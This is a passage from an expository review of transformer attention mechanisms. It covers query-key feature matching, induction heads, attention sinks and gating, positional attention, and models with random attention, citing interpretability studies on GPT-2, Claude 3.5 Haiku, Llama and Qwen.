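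In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much of a head's behaviour in GPT-2 small a list of such pairs can describe. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and looked for pairs of input features that would activate a given output feature. In one first-layer head, a single pair explains most activations of one output feature: the current token is "then", and "If" occurs earlier in the text.

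They turned such pairs into rules, each predicting that the output feature will be active whenever the current position has the query feature and any earlier position has the key feature. About 100 pairs per feature were enough to describe most output features well. Features in later layers needed more pairs, and the predictions for them were worse. The test was fairly lenient, because the rules only had to separate the texts with the highest activations from texts with none.

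### Induction heads

The best-known pairing is in induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. These heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives the example ABCAB, where an induction head at the second B attends to C, which helps predict another C.

Two heads in different layers have to cooperate to do this. Take a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt":

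1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to "Aunt", the token before it. It adds a feature to the residual stream at "Sally" that stands for "the token before this one is 'Aunt'".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "Aunt" from the feature "this token is 'Aunt'".
3. The induction head's QK matrix pairs "this token is X" with "the token before this one is X", so "Sally" gets a high score.
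4. The head's OV matrix copies the identity of the attended token, which makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the link between the two heads K-composition, a term from Elhage and colleagues, because the first head's output becomes part of the second head's key. A model with a single attention layer could not have this circuit, since the key at "Sally" would contain only "Sally" and its position in the text.

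The second "Aunt" attends to "Sally", a word that need not resemble it. If attention scores measured how similar two words are, it should attend to the first "Aunt" instead. The match is between two features that both concern the word "Aunt", one describing the current token and the other describing the token next to "Sally".

Researchers have tested this account in small models made only of attention layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, experiments that switch heads off show that induction heads help these models learn from the text in their context, and circuit analysis shows that induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. In larger models, according to the survey, the mechanism is more complex but still relies on matching repeated sequences.

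Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next one, use a variant of this matching. The current position is a blank, so it has no word of its own to match. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that earlier heads supply the blank and the attended token each with a neighbouring word. A later head then matches these two words. Some heads match the preceding words, and others match the following words.

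Induction heads can also match longer stretches of text. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can compare the recent text with every earlier stretch and give each a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. Each further matching token adds to the score and so multiplies the weight, as described above. Measurements of trained models in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) fit this idea. Tokens that followed a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as those that followed a one-token match, and tokens that followed a three-token match drew even more.

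The same measurements put the fame of induction heads in proportion. The classic one-token form accounted for less than 2 percent of all attention weight on prose. (The study switched off no heads, so its figures describe where attention went and not what it did for the predictions.)

### Two matches for one aunt

The textbook account predicts what Kamath and colleagues would find when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". An earlier Anthropic method had traced the information from the first "Sally" to the end of the prompt, but it took the attention weights as given, so it could not explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

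Kamath and colleagues expanded the scores of the heads that carried this information and found one pairing that raised the score of any name and another that raised the score of names of aunts and uncles in particular. The feature "name of an aunt or uncle" is active at "Sally" because earlier heads had moved information there from "Aunt". Those earlier heads act as previous-token heads, but they also matched partly on content. The largest terms in their scores paired "first name" features at "Sally" with "title before a name" features at "Aunt", which are also active on words like "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues did not analyze the effect of word order.

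To test the explanation, they chose the heads that contributed most to the copying, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only from the input that these heads used to compute their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead.

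The result shows that copying on this prompt required the match, and that the general preference for names was not enough to replace it. The large number of heads may reflect compensation, with heads in later layers starting to attend to "Sally" when others stop. Kamath and colleagues found some support for this, since they needed fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention weights of all the others fixed.

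They then changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two query features and two key features stood out, but only two of the four possible pairs contributed strongly:

| Query feature at "Mary" | Key feature "token after 'Mary'" | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

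If the head compared the tokens along a single direction, each query feature would interact with both key features, and all four entries would be large. Two entries are weak, which indicates that the head makes two separate matches, one on a particular word and one on a category, and adds their contributions to the same score. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification because they saw several other pairings, including one in which the query-side bias raised the score of names in general.

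Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used a different method and got a similar result for an induction head in GPT-2 small. They split the model's weight matrices into simple components and linked each to a feature. In this head, a query component that is active on names pairs with a key component that is active on tokens after names. When they deleted the pair from the weights, the induction pattern weakened sharply. But this pairing can't explain why the head would attend to the token after "John" rather than the token after another name, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not isolate that more specific signal.

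### Pairings between unlike properties

Induction still involves the same word or category on both sides, but many other pairings do not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also splits the weight matrices into components, in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It describes a query component that is active on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and a key component that is active on "it". Together the two raise the attention from the verb to the pronoun. "Is" and "it" are not alike, but recognising phrases such as "it is unusual" helps a model because they tend to continue in particular ways.

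The query component was active on most linking verbs, but it affected the model's output mainly when "it", "there" or "here" came before the verb. (A second key component covers "there" and "here".) We would expect this from a product of two features, which is zero when either is missing. A verb late in a text also often attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. The pair of components predicts this mistake, but we would not expect it if the head were searching for the verb's subject.

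In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found pairings of query and key features that depend on the task. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). Features for "opposite" in the queries and for "adjective" in the keys contributed to the scores of the heads involved. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to answer with "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

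In their multiple-choice example, the question is what year the Second World War ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the heads that moved information about option B to the end of the prompt, a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question interacted with a key feature for "correct answer". The query-side bias also interacted with "correct answer", so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to choose one.

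To check this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys at option B and added it at A or C. These edits changed the model's answer, which the researchers took to confirm the mechanism.

The search analogy fits fairly well here, because the query is in effect a request for the correct answer and one option has the matching label. But the score depends mostly on that label, and earlier layers have already marked 1945 as correct before the head computes its scores. Kamath and colleagues only partly traced how this happens, to features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the question itself, because error terms hid the rest. Even a complete explanation of the attention score would therefore not explain how the model identified the correct answer.

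### Measuring a match directly

Dictionaries of features take a lot of compute to train and are never complete. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need one. The researchers choose a property, such as the category of a word, and the method finds the part of the query and key space in which a head compares it.

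The method uses the table $q k^\top$, which contains every number in a query times every number in a key. The entries on its diagonal add up to the dot product, so the table shows how the score comes about in more detail than the score itself. The researchers average the table over many pairs in which the chosen property matches, which gives $C^+$, and over pairs in which it doesn't, which gives $C^-$. Everything else should be the same on average in both groups, so it cancels in the difference:

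$$\Delta C = C^+ - C^- = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. Pan and colleagues applied the same method to the QK matrices of vision transformers. The rank of the property is the number of pairs needed to account for 99 percent of $\Delta C$ (measured by the sum of its squared entries), and it indicates how many dimensions the head uses for the comparison.

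For example, suppose queries and keys have two numbers each. The first is +1 for animals and −1 for fruits, and the second is +1 or −1 at random. When the categories match, the product of the first numbers is always 1, and when they differ it is always −1. All the other products average out to 0. This gives

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

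The result has rank 1, and its only pair of directions is (1, 0) for queries and (1, 0) for keys. The diagonal sums to 2, which is the average amount by which a match in category raises the dot product.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a task with a known correct result. They trained a single attention head on sets of 16 items, each with two hidden properties and one of ten labels. A selector shared both properties with one item, and the head had to attend to that item and report its label. Different random matrices turned the properties into vectors for selectors and for items, so a selector did not resemble its item until training aligned the two. In most settings the heads reached 99 percent accuracy.

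When both properties fit within the head's dimensions, the method found the correct rank for each. When the researchers swapped the parts of two keys that encoded the two properties, all the attention moved from the correct item to the other one. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less attention. When the two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head encoded them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the true ranks.

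They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Some of its heads select the items in a list that belong to a requested category. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), $\Delta C$ had rank 1, so the five categories take up only five dimensions. In those dimensions, queries and keys for the same category lined up. On 1,000 new prompts, the researchers swapped the components in these five dimensions between an item of the requested category and an item of another. Attention shifted to the wrong item, for instance from a fruit to an animal, and by much more than when they swapped five random dimensions. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads must also use properties that the method had not captured.

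A second experiment concerned the way the model keeps track of what belongs together. The prompts listed nine objects in nine boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and then asked which box held one of them. Previous research had found two ways in which models solve this. They can use the order, so that the second object goes with the second box, or the identity of the word, so that "jam" goes with the box that held jam. Lee and colleagues looked for both in nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time:

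| Property | Rank in Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Each of five categories | 1 |
| Order of the object and its box | usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object's word | usually 9 or 10 |

Swapping either the order part or the word part of the keys moved some of the attention to a wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps of the same rank had almost no effect. The heads were making two comparisons at once, as in the "Mary Sue" prompt. The attended token here is the letter of the box, which does not resemble "jam", so the match must again depend on information that earlier layers added at that position.

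Lee and colleagues also divided the scores into a share from order, a share from word identity and an unexplained remainder. In their example, word identity contributed more than order to one head's scores, though they caution that the larger number of dimensions may account for this. The division also revealed errors that the final weights would have hidden, because each property on its own gave some support to a wrong box.

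### From rhymes to relevance

Lee and colleagues chose the properties and then looked for heads that use them. With HeadVis, Luger and colleagues instead started from a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, looked at where it attends across ordinary text, and tried to work out what it matches. Three of their cases show how much the difficulty of working this out varies.

The easiest example was an induction head that works with rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This follows the same pattern as ordinary induction, except that the shared property is a sound. A query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, which makes sense because a line is likely to end on the rhyme. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match antonyms, words across languages,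 kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Heads that match exact tokens tended to be in early layers, and those that match more loosely tended to be in middle layers.

One head in an early layer has three unrelated behaviours. Researchers had previously studied it as part of a mechanism that tracks line length, in which it attends from one line break to an earlier one. It also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". And because the model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", it attends from the last three digits to the "1". The queries and keys for the three behaviours form clearly separate clusters. No single description of what this head's queries match would cover all three, so explaining a high score in a given text requires identifying which pair of features produced it.

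Even the simplest of these behaviours had a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs showed. The largest terms in the score paired a feature for the token "1" with features for the three digits that follow, which suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

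The hardest case was one of the heads that select the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts in which it attended most strongly contained such a question. Across a wider range of texts, including sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, its keys had features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and its queries had features for being about to produce such content. The features differed between kinds of text. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature was nearly at right angles to these other relevance features, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together.

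Luger and colleagues' best guess is that all of this is one general behaviour, though they are not fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and could not state the behaviour precisely enough to check it against every text. "Relevant content" may be an accurate description of what this head matches, but like "similar after a learned projection", it would fit almost any high score.

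### Choosing the features

The better cases still support much of the idea that attention is matching. "Name of an aunt or uncle" and "the object's place in the list" are specific properties that take up a small part of the query and key space. The experiments would have refuted the proposed match if the model had kept copying "Sally" after the researchers removed the key feature, or if random swaps had moved as much attention as targeted ones. Some tested matches run in reverse. Discordance heads, for example, attend from a colour to "banana" when the two don't fit. The analogy needs one amendment because a head often makes several matches at once and attends according to their sum.

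These successes depend on having the right features. Lee and colleagues have to decide in advance what counts as a match, so their method can't find a property they didn't think of. A head may also divide properties differently than the researchers do, as in their toy task, where it split each property they had defined into several independent parts. A dictionary from a sparse autoencoder removes the need to choose properties in advance, but it leaves an error term that may contain the interaction that matters. Friedman and colleagues add that the features in such a dictionary are not necessarily the best units for describing attention.

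A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention to recent tokens depended on one component of the query matrices that spanned several heads. Removing this component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly.

### Competition between keys

Even a complete list of pairs explains only the score, and softmax turns scores into weights by comparing all the positions in a text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that we therefore can't tell from the score between two features whether a key will get the most weight for a given query. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", we may also need to know why it did not attend to the other words. Kamath and colleagues' method computes the terms for those words, including negative ones, but they still have to search through them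 by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher than B. They had examined one pair of positions at a time, which would not reveal such a rule.

Friedman and colleagues found direct evidence of competition in GPT-2 small. One output feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends to an earlier "://". If "twitter" also occurs in the text, it acts as a distractor, drawing attention away from "://" and making the output feature less active. The paper gives figures ranging from over a quarter to a majority for the share of output features that have such a distractor. A distractor was present in 5 to 25 percent of the texts that contained a given pair.

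They tested the effect in the first layer by placing one to four copies of a distractor word at the start of a text. The more copies they added, the less active the output feature became. Attention has not yet moved information between positions at this layer, so the copies cannot have changed the original pair's features, only its place in the text. The pair still matched, but the added copies took some of the attention weight.

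## High attention weights without a good match

The second step of the argument assumes that a high attention weight means a good match. But a position can get a high weight even when nothing about its word fits the query. This happens far more often than the reverse, where a good match gets a low weight, as with the distractor words in GPT-2 small.

### What a weight compares

Attention weights show which of the available keys matches a query best, but not whether any of them matches well. Suppose a query can attend to only two positions and has scores of 5 and 3 for them. Both keys then point in broadly the same direction as the query, and softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the scores were −5 and −7, both keys would point away from the query, but the weights would be the same because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 2 in both cases.

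A search can return nothing, but the weights a standard attention head assigns at each position must sum to 1. The extreme case is the first position in a model that generates text. It can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head, whatever its query and key are.

Low weights are just as ambiguous. An equally good match, with a score of 5, gets a weight of 0.13 alongside 1,000 other positions that score 0, but only 0.0015 alongside 100,000 of them.

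Reading the scores instead of the weights wouldn't solve the problem. In the original design, if we added the same vector $c$ to every key in a head, all the scores for a given query would change by the same amount, $q \cdot c / \sqrt{d_k}$, and the weights would stay the same. Training therefore puts no pressure on the model to make a score of 0, or any other score, mean "no match".

A head would have a fixed standard if one position always got the same score. The table adds such a position, with a score of 0, to the two examples:

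| Scores of the two positions | Their weights alone | Their weights with the added position | Weight of the added position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.876 and 0.118 | 0.006 |
| −5 and −7 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.007 and 0.001 | 0.992 |

With the added position, the weights distinguish good matches from bad ones, because that position gets nearly all the weight when the others match poorly. Most large language models develop something close to this during training.

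### Attention sinks

In most trained transformers, many heads give much of their weight to the first token of the text, which is often a special marker for the beginning and has no meaning itself. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces observations of this pattern back to 2019, when researchers called it "null attention" or a "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

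Xiao and colleagues introduced the present name, attention sink, in 2023 while looking for an efficient way to run models on endless streams of text. One way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of recent tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, then rose by orders of magnitude. Permanently keeping the first four tokens was enough to prevent this. Softmax may explain the rise, because it makes the weights sum to 1. If a token with 80 percent of the weight is removed, each remaining weight becomes five times as large.

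Barbero and colleagues measured sinks in Meta's Llama 3.1 models by counting the heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These made up 46 percent of the 1,024 heads in the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and 78 percent of the 16,128 heads in the largest, with 405 billion. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token got 46.7 percent of all attention weight in a 15-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and 83 percent in one layer. So it is ordinary for most of the weight in the sentence about the chicken and the road to fall on the opening "The", and this is not evidence that the word helped the model choose between "tired" and "wide".

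Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the first token attracts this attention in Llama and Qwen models:

1. Because the first token can attend only to itself, each early attention layer applies the same linear map to its vector in every text. This steers the vector towards a particular direction.
2. One or two early feed-forward networks strongly amplify vectors that point in this direction. They add enormous values, often in the thousands, to a few of the vector's numbers.
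3. Before each later attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The enormous values dominate the result and the other numbers shrink to almost nothing, so nearly the same vector comes out whatever the token was.
4. The first token's key is then nearly the same in every text. In heads with a sink, the other tokens' queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and the first token gets the highest score.

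Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models. In each model, more than 98 percent of tokens developed the enormous values when they came first in the input, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also become sinks because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers, much as a first token does.

Attention sinks can form without the enormous values. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different kind of rescaling, its largest values were about 25 times smaller than in the ordinary version, but 61 percent of its heads still had a sink, compared with 46 percent in the ordinary version.

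The queries do match the sink's key in a purely geometric sense, but this key contains almost nothing about the first word, so we can't learn anything about that word from the match. The sink does make the other weights more informative. Its key barely changes from text to text, so it resembles the added position in the table, and an ordinary word can get a high weight only by outscoring it. The sink's score isn't quite fixed, because it still depends on the query. Even so, a weight of 0.6 on "road" is better evidence of a match in a head with a strong sink than in a head without one.

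### What sinks are for

The most common explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head that puts all its attention weight there adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. The marker has the shortest value vector of all and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly any when it attends to the marker.

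Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax attention sometimes requires a sink. The proof uses an artificial task modelled on such heads. Each sequence contains one trigger token, where the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first. Everywhere else it must output zero. With a single attention layer, the error can approach zero only if the weight on the first token approaches 1 at every later position except the trigger. The head uses the values of ordinary tokens to compute the average, so they can't all be zero. Only the first token, which has no content in this task, can safely have a value of zero. With several layers, at least one must have a sink at some position.

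Ran-Milo also replaced softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, and a head can solve the task without putting any weight on the first token. Small models trained on the task behaved as the theory predicts.

Softmax may not be the only cause of sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token also dominates in Mamba, a type of network without softmax attention, and that this dominance grows in deeper layers. But Ran-Milo cites earlier research that found no sinks in Mamba-based models. The findings may differ because researchers have to choose what to count as attention in such a network before they can measure it.

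Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks switch heads off, but they think the underlying purpose is to slow down mixing. Each attention layer adds averages of other positions' values to a position's vector. After many layers, the vectors can become so similar that the model loses information that distinguished them. The problem should get worse with more layers and longer texts, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. The Llama 3.1 results fit this prediction, as do results from models of about 120 million parameters that the researchers trained on equal amounts of text cut into pieces of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token pieces and much more common in those trained on longer pieces.

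In a more direct test, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions in Gemma 7B changed. The effect spread much further when they left out the marker at the beginning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that relies on the marker may stop working without it. In the researchers' own small models trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

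Sun and colleagues' results do not fit the mixing account well. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on texts of up to 4,096 tokens but varied which positions counted towards training. When all positions counted, 46 percent of heads had a sink. The share fell to 13 percent when only positions after the first 1,024 counted, and to 1 percent when only those after the first 2,048 did. If sinks protected the model from too much mixing in long texts, they should have been most useful when only later positions counted. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words, by giving them somewhere to put the weight that distant words would otherwise get. Their models were nearly 60 times the size of Barbero and colleagues' models, which makes the two sets of experiments hard to compare.

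Some sinks do contribute to the output. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds in the vision transformer DINOv2. Some had values less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary patches. Others had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which could distribute shared information across the image. Both kinds look like vertical stripes on a chart of attention weights. Removing the contribution of the longer values affected the model's final layer, but setting the short values to zero hardly did. Fesser and colleagues studied only image models, but in *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that sinks in language models can oppose the contributions of other tokens.

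### Giving heads a way to abstain

If heads use sinks because they can't abstain, an off switch should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

$$y_i' = g_i \odot y_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the weighted sum of values at position $i$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means each number in the output gets its own multiplier. The gate depends on the current position's vector, so a head can be on for one token and off for the next.

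They trained versions of their 15-billion-parameter model with different gates and measured the share of attention on the first token:

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each head's output, one multiplier per number | 4.8% |
| On each head's output, one multiplier per head | 7.3% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the values, computed from the attended position | 29.7% |
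| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

A gate removed the sink only if it belonged to a single head, responded to the current token and could shut almost completely. We would expect these properties to matter if sinks let individual heads do nothing for particular queries. The successful gates were also nearly shut most of the time, with average multipliers of 0.12 and 0.17. Sun and colleagues found much the same in their own models, where gates of this kind cut the share of heads with a sink from 46 percent to about 5 percent.

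These experiments show that a model can work without a sink, but they don't refute the mixing account, because a closed gate also prevents mixing. The version with the best gate predicted text slightly better than the ungated one. In smaller models, the benefit was largest for texts much longer than those used in training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 59 on a test of long texts, compared with 32 for the ungated one. At 32,000 tokens, a length both had trained on, their scores were almost equal.

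A gate and a sink are closely related mathematically. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding a fixed term $e^b$ to the total in softmax is the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by

$$g = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_j e^{s_j} - b\Big)$$

The added position in the earlier table corresponds to $b = 0$, if its value vector is zero. The formula then gives a gate of 0.994 for the scores 5 and 3, and of 0.008 for −5 and −7, so the gate closes when all the scores are low. Qiu and colleagues' gate is more flexible, since it doesn't have to depend on the scores.

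Some large models now use gated attention. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has it in its full-attention layers, which are a quarter of the total. Rizwan and colleagues describe a similar gate in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Attention charts of such models may look more like search results, because the stripe at the first token has largely gone. But the weights still sum to 1 and don't reflect the gate, so a head can put 0.9 of its weight on "road" while its gate reduces the output to almost nothing. In an ungated head, a large weight on the sink is at least a sign that the head may be idle.

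Other results from 2026 are mixed. In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, gating eliminated the sinks that seemed to do nothing, but it increased the number that seemed to distribute information. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with about a million parameters. They conclude that the training task, not the architecture, produces the sink, because changing the task removed almost all of it. Results from models this small are weak evidence against results at 15 billion parameters. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, considers gating effective but notes that researchers still don't understand well how gates come to replace sinks during training.

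### Attention by position

Positions other than sinks can also get high weights regardless of their words. A previous-token head can give the preceding position a high weight whatever word is there, but this requires information about order, which the dot product of two word vectors does not provide.

Most current language models supply it with rotary position embeddings. These divide the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treat each pair as a point on a plane, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If query and key both move one place along, both rotate by the same extra angle and their dot product doesn't change. The score therefore depends on the two vectors and the distance between them:

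$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The matrix $R_{i-j}$ performs the rotation for the distance $i-j$. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, so some are sensitive to small distances and others to large ones.

A simple example shows how this can produce a high weight without any shared content. Suppose a head has only one pair, which rotates by 30 degrees per position, and gives every token the same query and the same key. Before the rotation, the key is 30 degrees ahead of the query. At a distance of one token, the rotation cancels this difference exactly, so the two line up. If the highest possible score is 20, the fourth token of a text attends as follows:

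| Attended token | Angle between query and key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 30° | 17.3 | 0.06 |
| One back | 0° | 20 | 0.88 |
| Two back | 30° | 17.3 | 0.06 |
| Three back | 60° | 10 | 0.00 |

The previous token gets 88 percent of the weight, and it would get the same weight if it were any other word. One could still call this a search, but it is a search by position, so we can't infer anything about the word from its weight.

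Bushnaq and colleagues found a trained version of this mechanism in their small language model. One head gave about 60 percent of its weight to the previous token on average, and favoured it even in random strings of tokens. The head's largest query component mattered on 97 percent of tokens and its largest key component on nearly 100 percent, so the two carry very little information about which word is present. They interacted most strongly at short distances in several heads of the layer. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across those heads.

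The heads seem to take mostly different information from the recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the behaviour over several heads because each can read only a small part of the residual stream, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". Together they direct attention to the boundaries between parts of a text. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and one can attend to those much further away. Here the key depends on the word it comes from, but the query still does not depend on the current word. Most attention scores in this layer seem to involve at least one component that is active on nearly every token. The researchers had to look specifically for a behaviour that depended on both the query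 word and the key word, and found it in the pairing of linking verbs with "it" and "there".

Position and content can also both contribute to an attention weight. The previous-token heads that linked "Sally" to "Aunt" in Claude 3.5 Haiku matched partly on names and titles. A high weight on the previous token may therefore come from its position, its content or both, and the weight alone can't show which.

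### Models without learned matching

Researchers can also test how much depends on matching by training models without it. An early example, the 2020 design Synthesizer, replaced the comparison of queries and keys with other ways of producing the weights, including fixed matrices. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) note that such models remained competitive on some benchmarks, and ask which tasks need matching.

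They compared a standard transformer with two altered versions. In one, called Frozen-QK, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ kept the random numbers they started with while training adjusted the rest of the model. In the other, called MixiT, the attention weights themselves were random and fixed, so every text got the same pattern whatever it said. (These weights could be negative, but those of each position still summed to 1.)

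| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value in a list of pairs | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

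In the look-up task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and has to produce that pair's second token. Induction heads solve this kind of problem. MixiT's 11 percent accuracy is no better than guessing, since picking one of the listed second tokens at random would be right about 13 percent of the time.

Frozen-QK's attention scores still depend on the content, so its 97 percent doesn't show that a model can retrieve information without matching queries and keys. Training can't change the QK matrix, but it can change the residual-stream vectors that the matrix compares. Dong and colleagues found that a working induction circuit had formed in this model, with a previous-token head in the first layer and a head that retrieved the correct token in the second. However, the model couldn't learn which properties to compare, and it did less well than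 the standard model when the lists got longer.

MixiT is the model that actually tests content matching. Its success with reviews makes sense, because words like "terrible" and "delicious" reveal a reviewer's opinion wherever they occur and whatever they attend to. A fixed mixture of positions is enough to collect this evidence, and the feed-forward networks can do the remaining computation. A fixed mixture is poorly suited to looking something up in the text, because the relevant position changes from input to input. Predicting ordinary prose requires both abilities, which may be why MixiT does clearly worse at it than the other models but still learns a good deal.

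We can't calculate from these results what percentage of attention is content matching, and the share of attention weight would be a poor measure of it. Most of the weight in the largest Llama 3.1 model goes to a token whose identity hardly matters, yet a model whose attention weights ignore content can't do the look-up task. MixiT's successes show that a model can do some tasks without matching, but not that ordinary models do them that way. A standard transformer that judges reviews may well match "not" with "delicious", even if a model with random attention weights is just as accurate without matching them.

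## How much an attended token contributes to a head's output

An attention weight can differ from the share of a head's output that comes from the attended position, because value vectors can differ in length and cancel one another out. The third step of the argument is that the two are equal. They are guaranteed to be equal if every position has the same value, but then the output is the same wherever the head attends.

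### What a head moves

Once $W_O$ has mapped it to the full length of the residual stream, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix. The product $W_{OV}\,x_j$ is the projected value of position $j$, the vector that this position would add to the residual stream if it got all the weight. Because training adjusts the OV matrix separately from the QK matrix, a token can have a key that matches many queries and a projected value close to zero.

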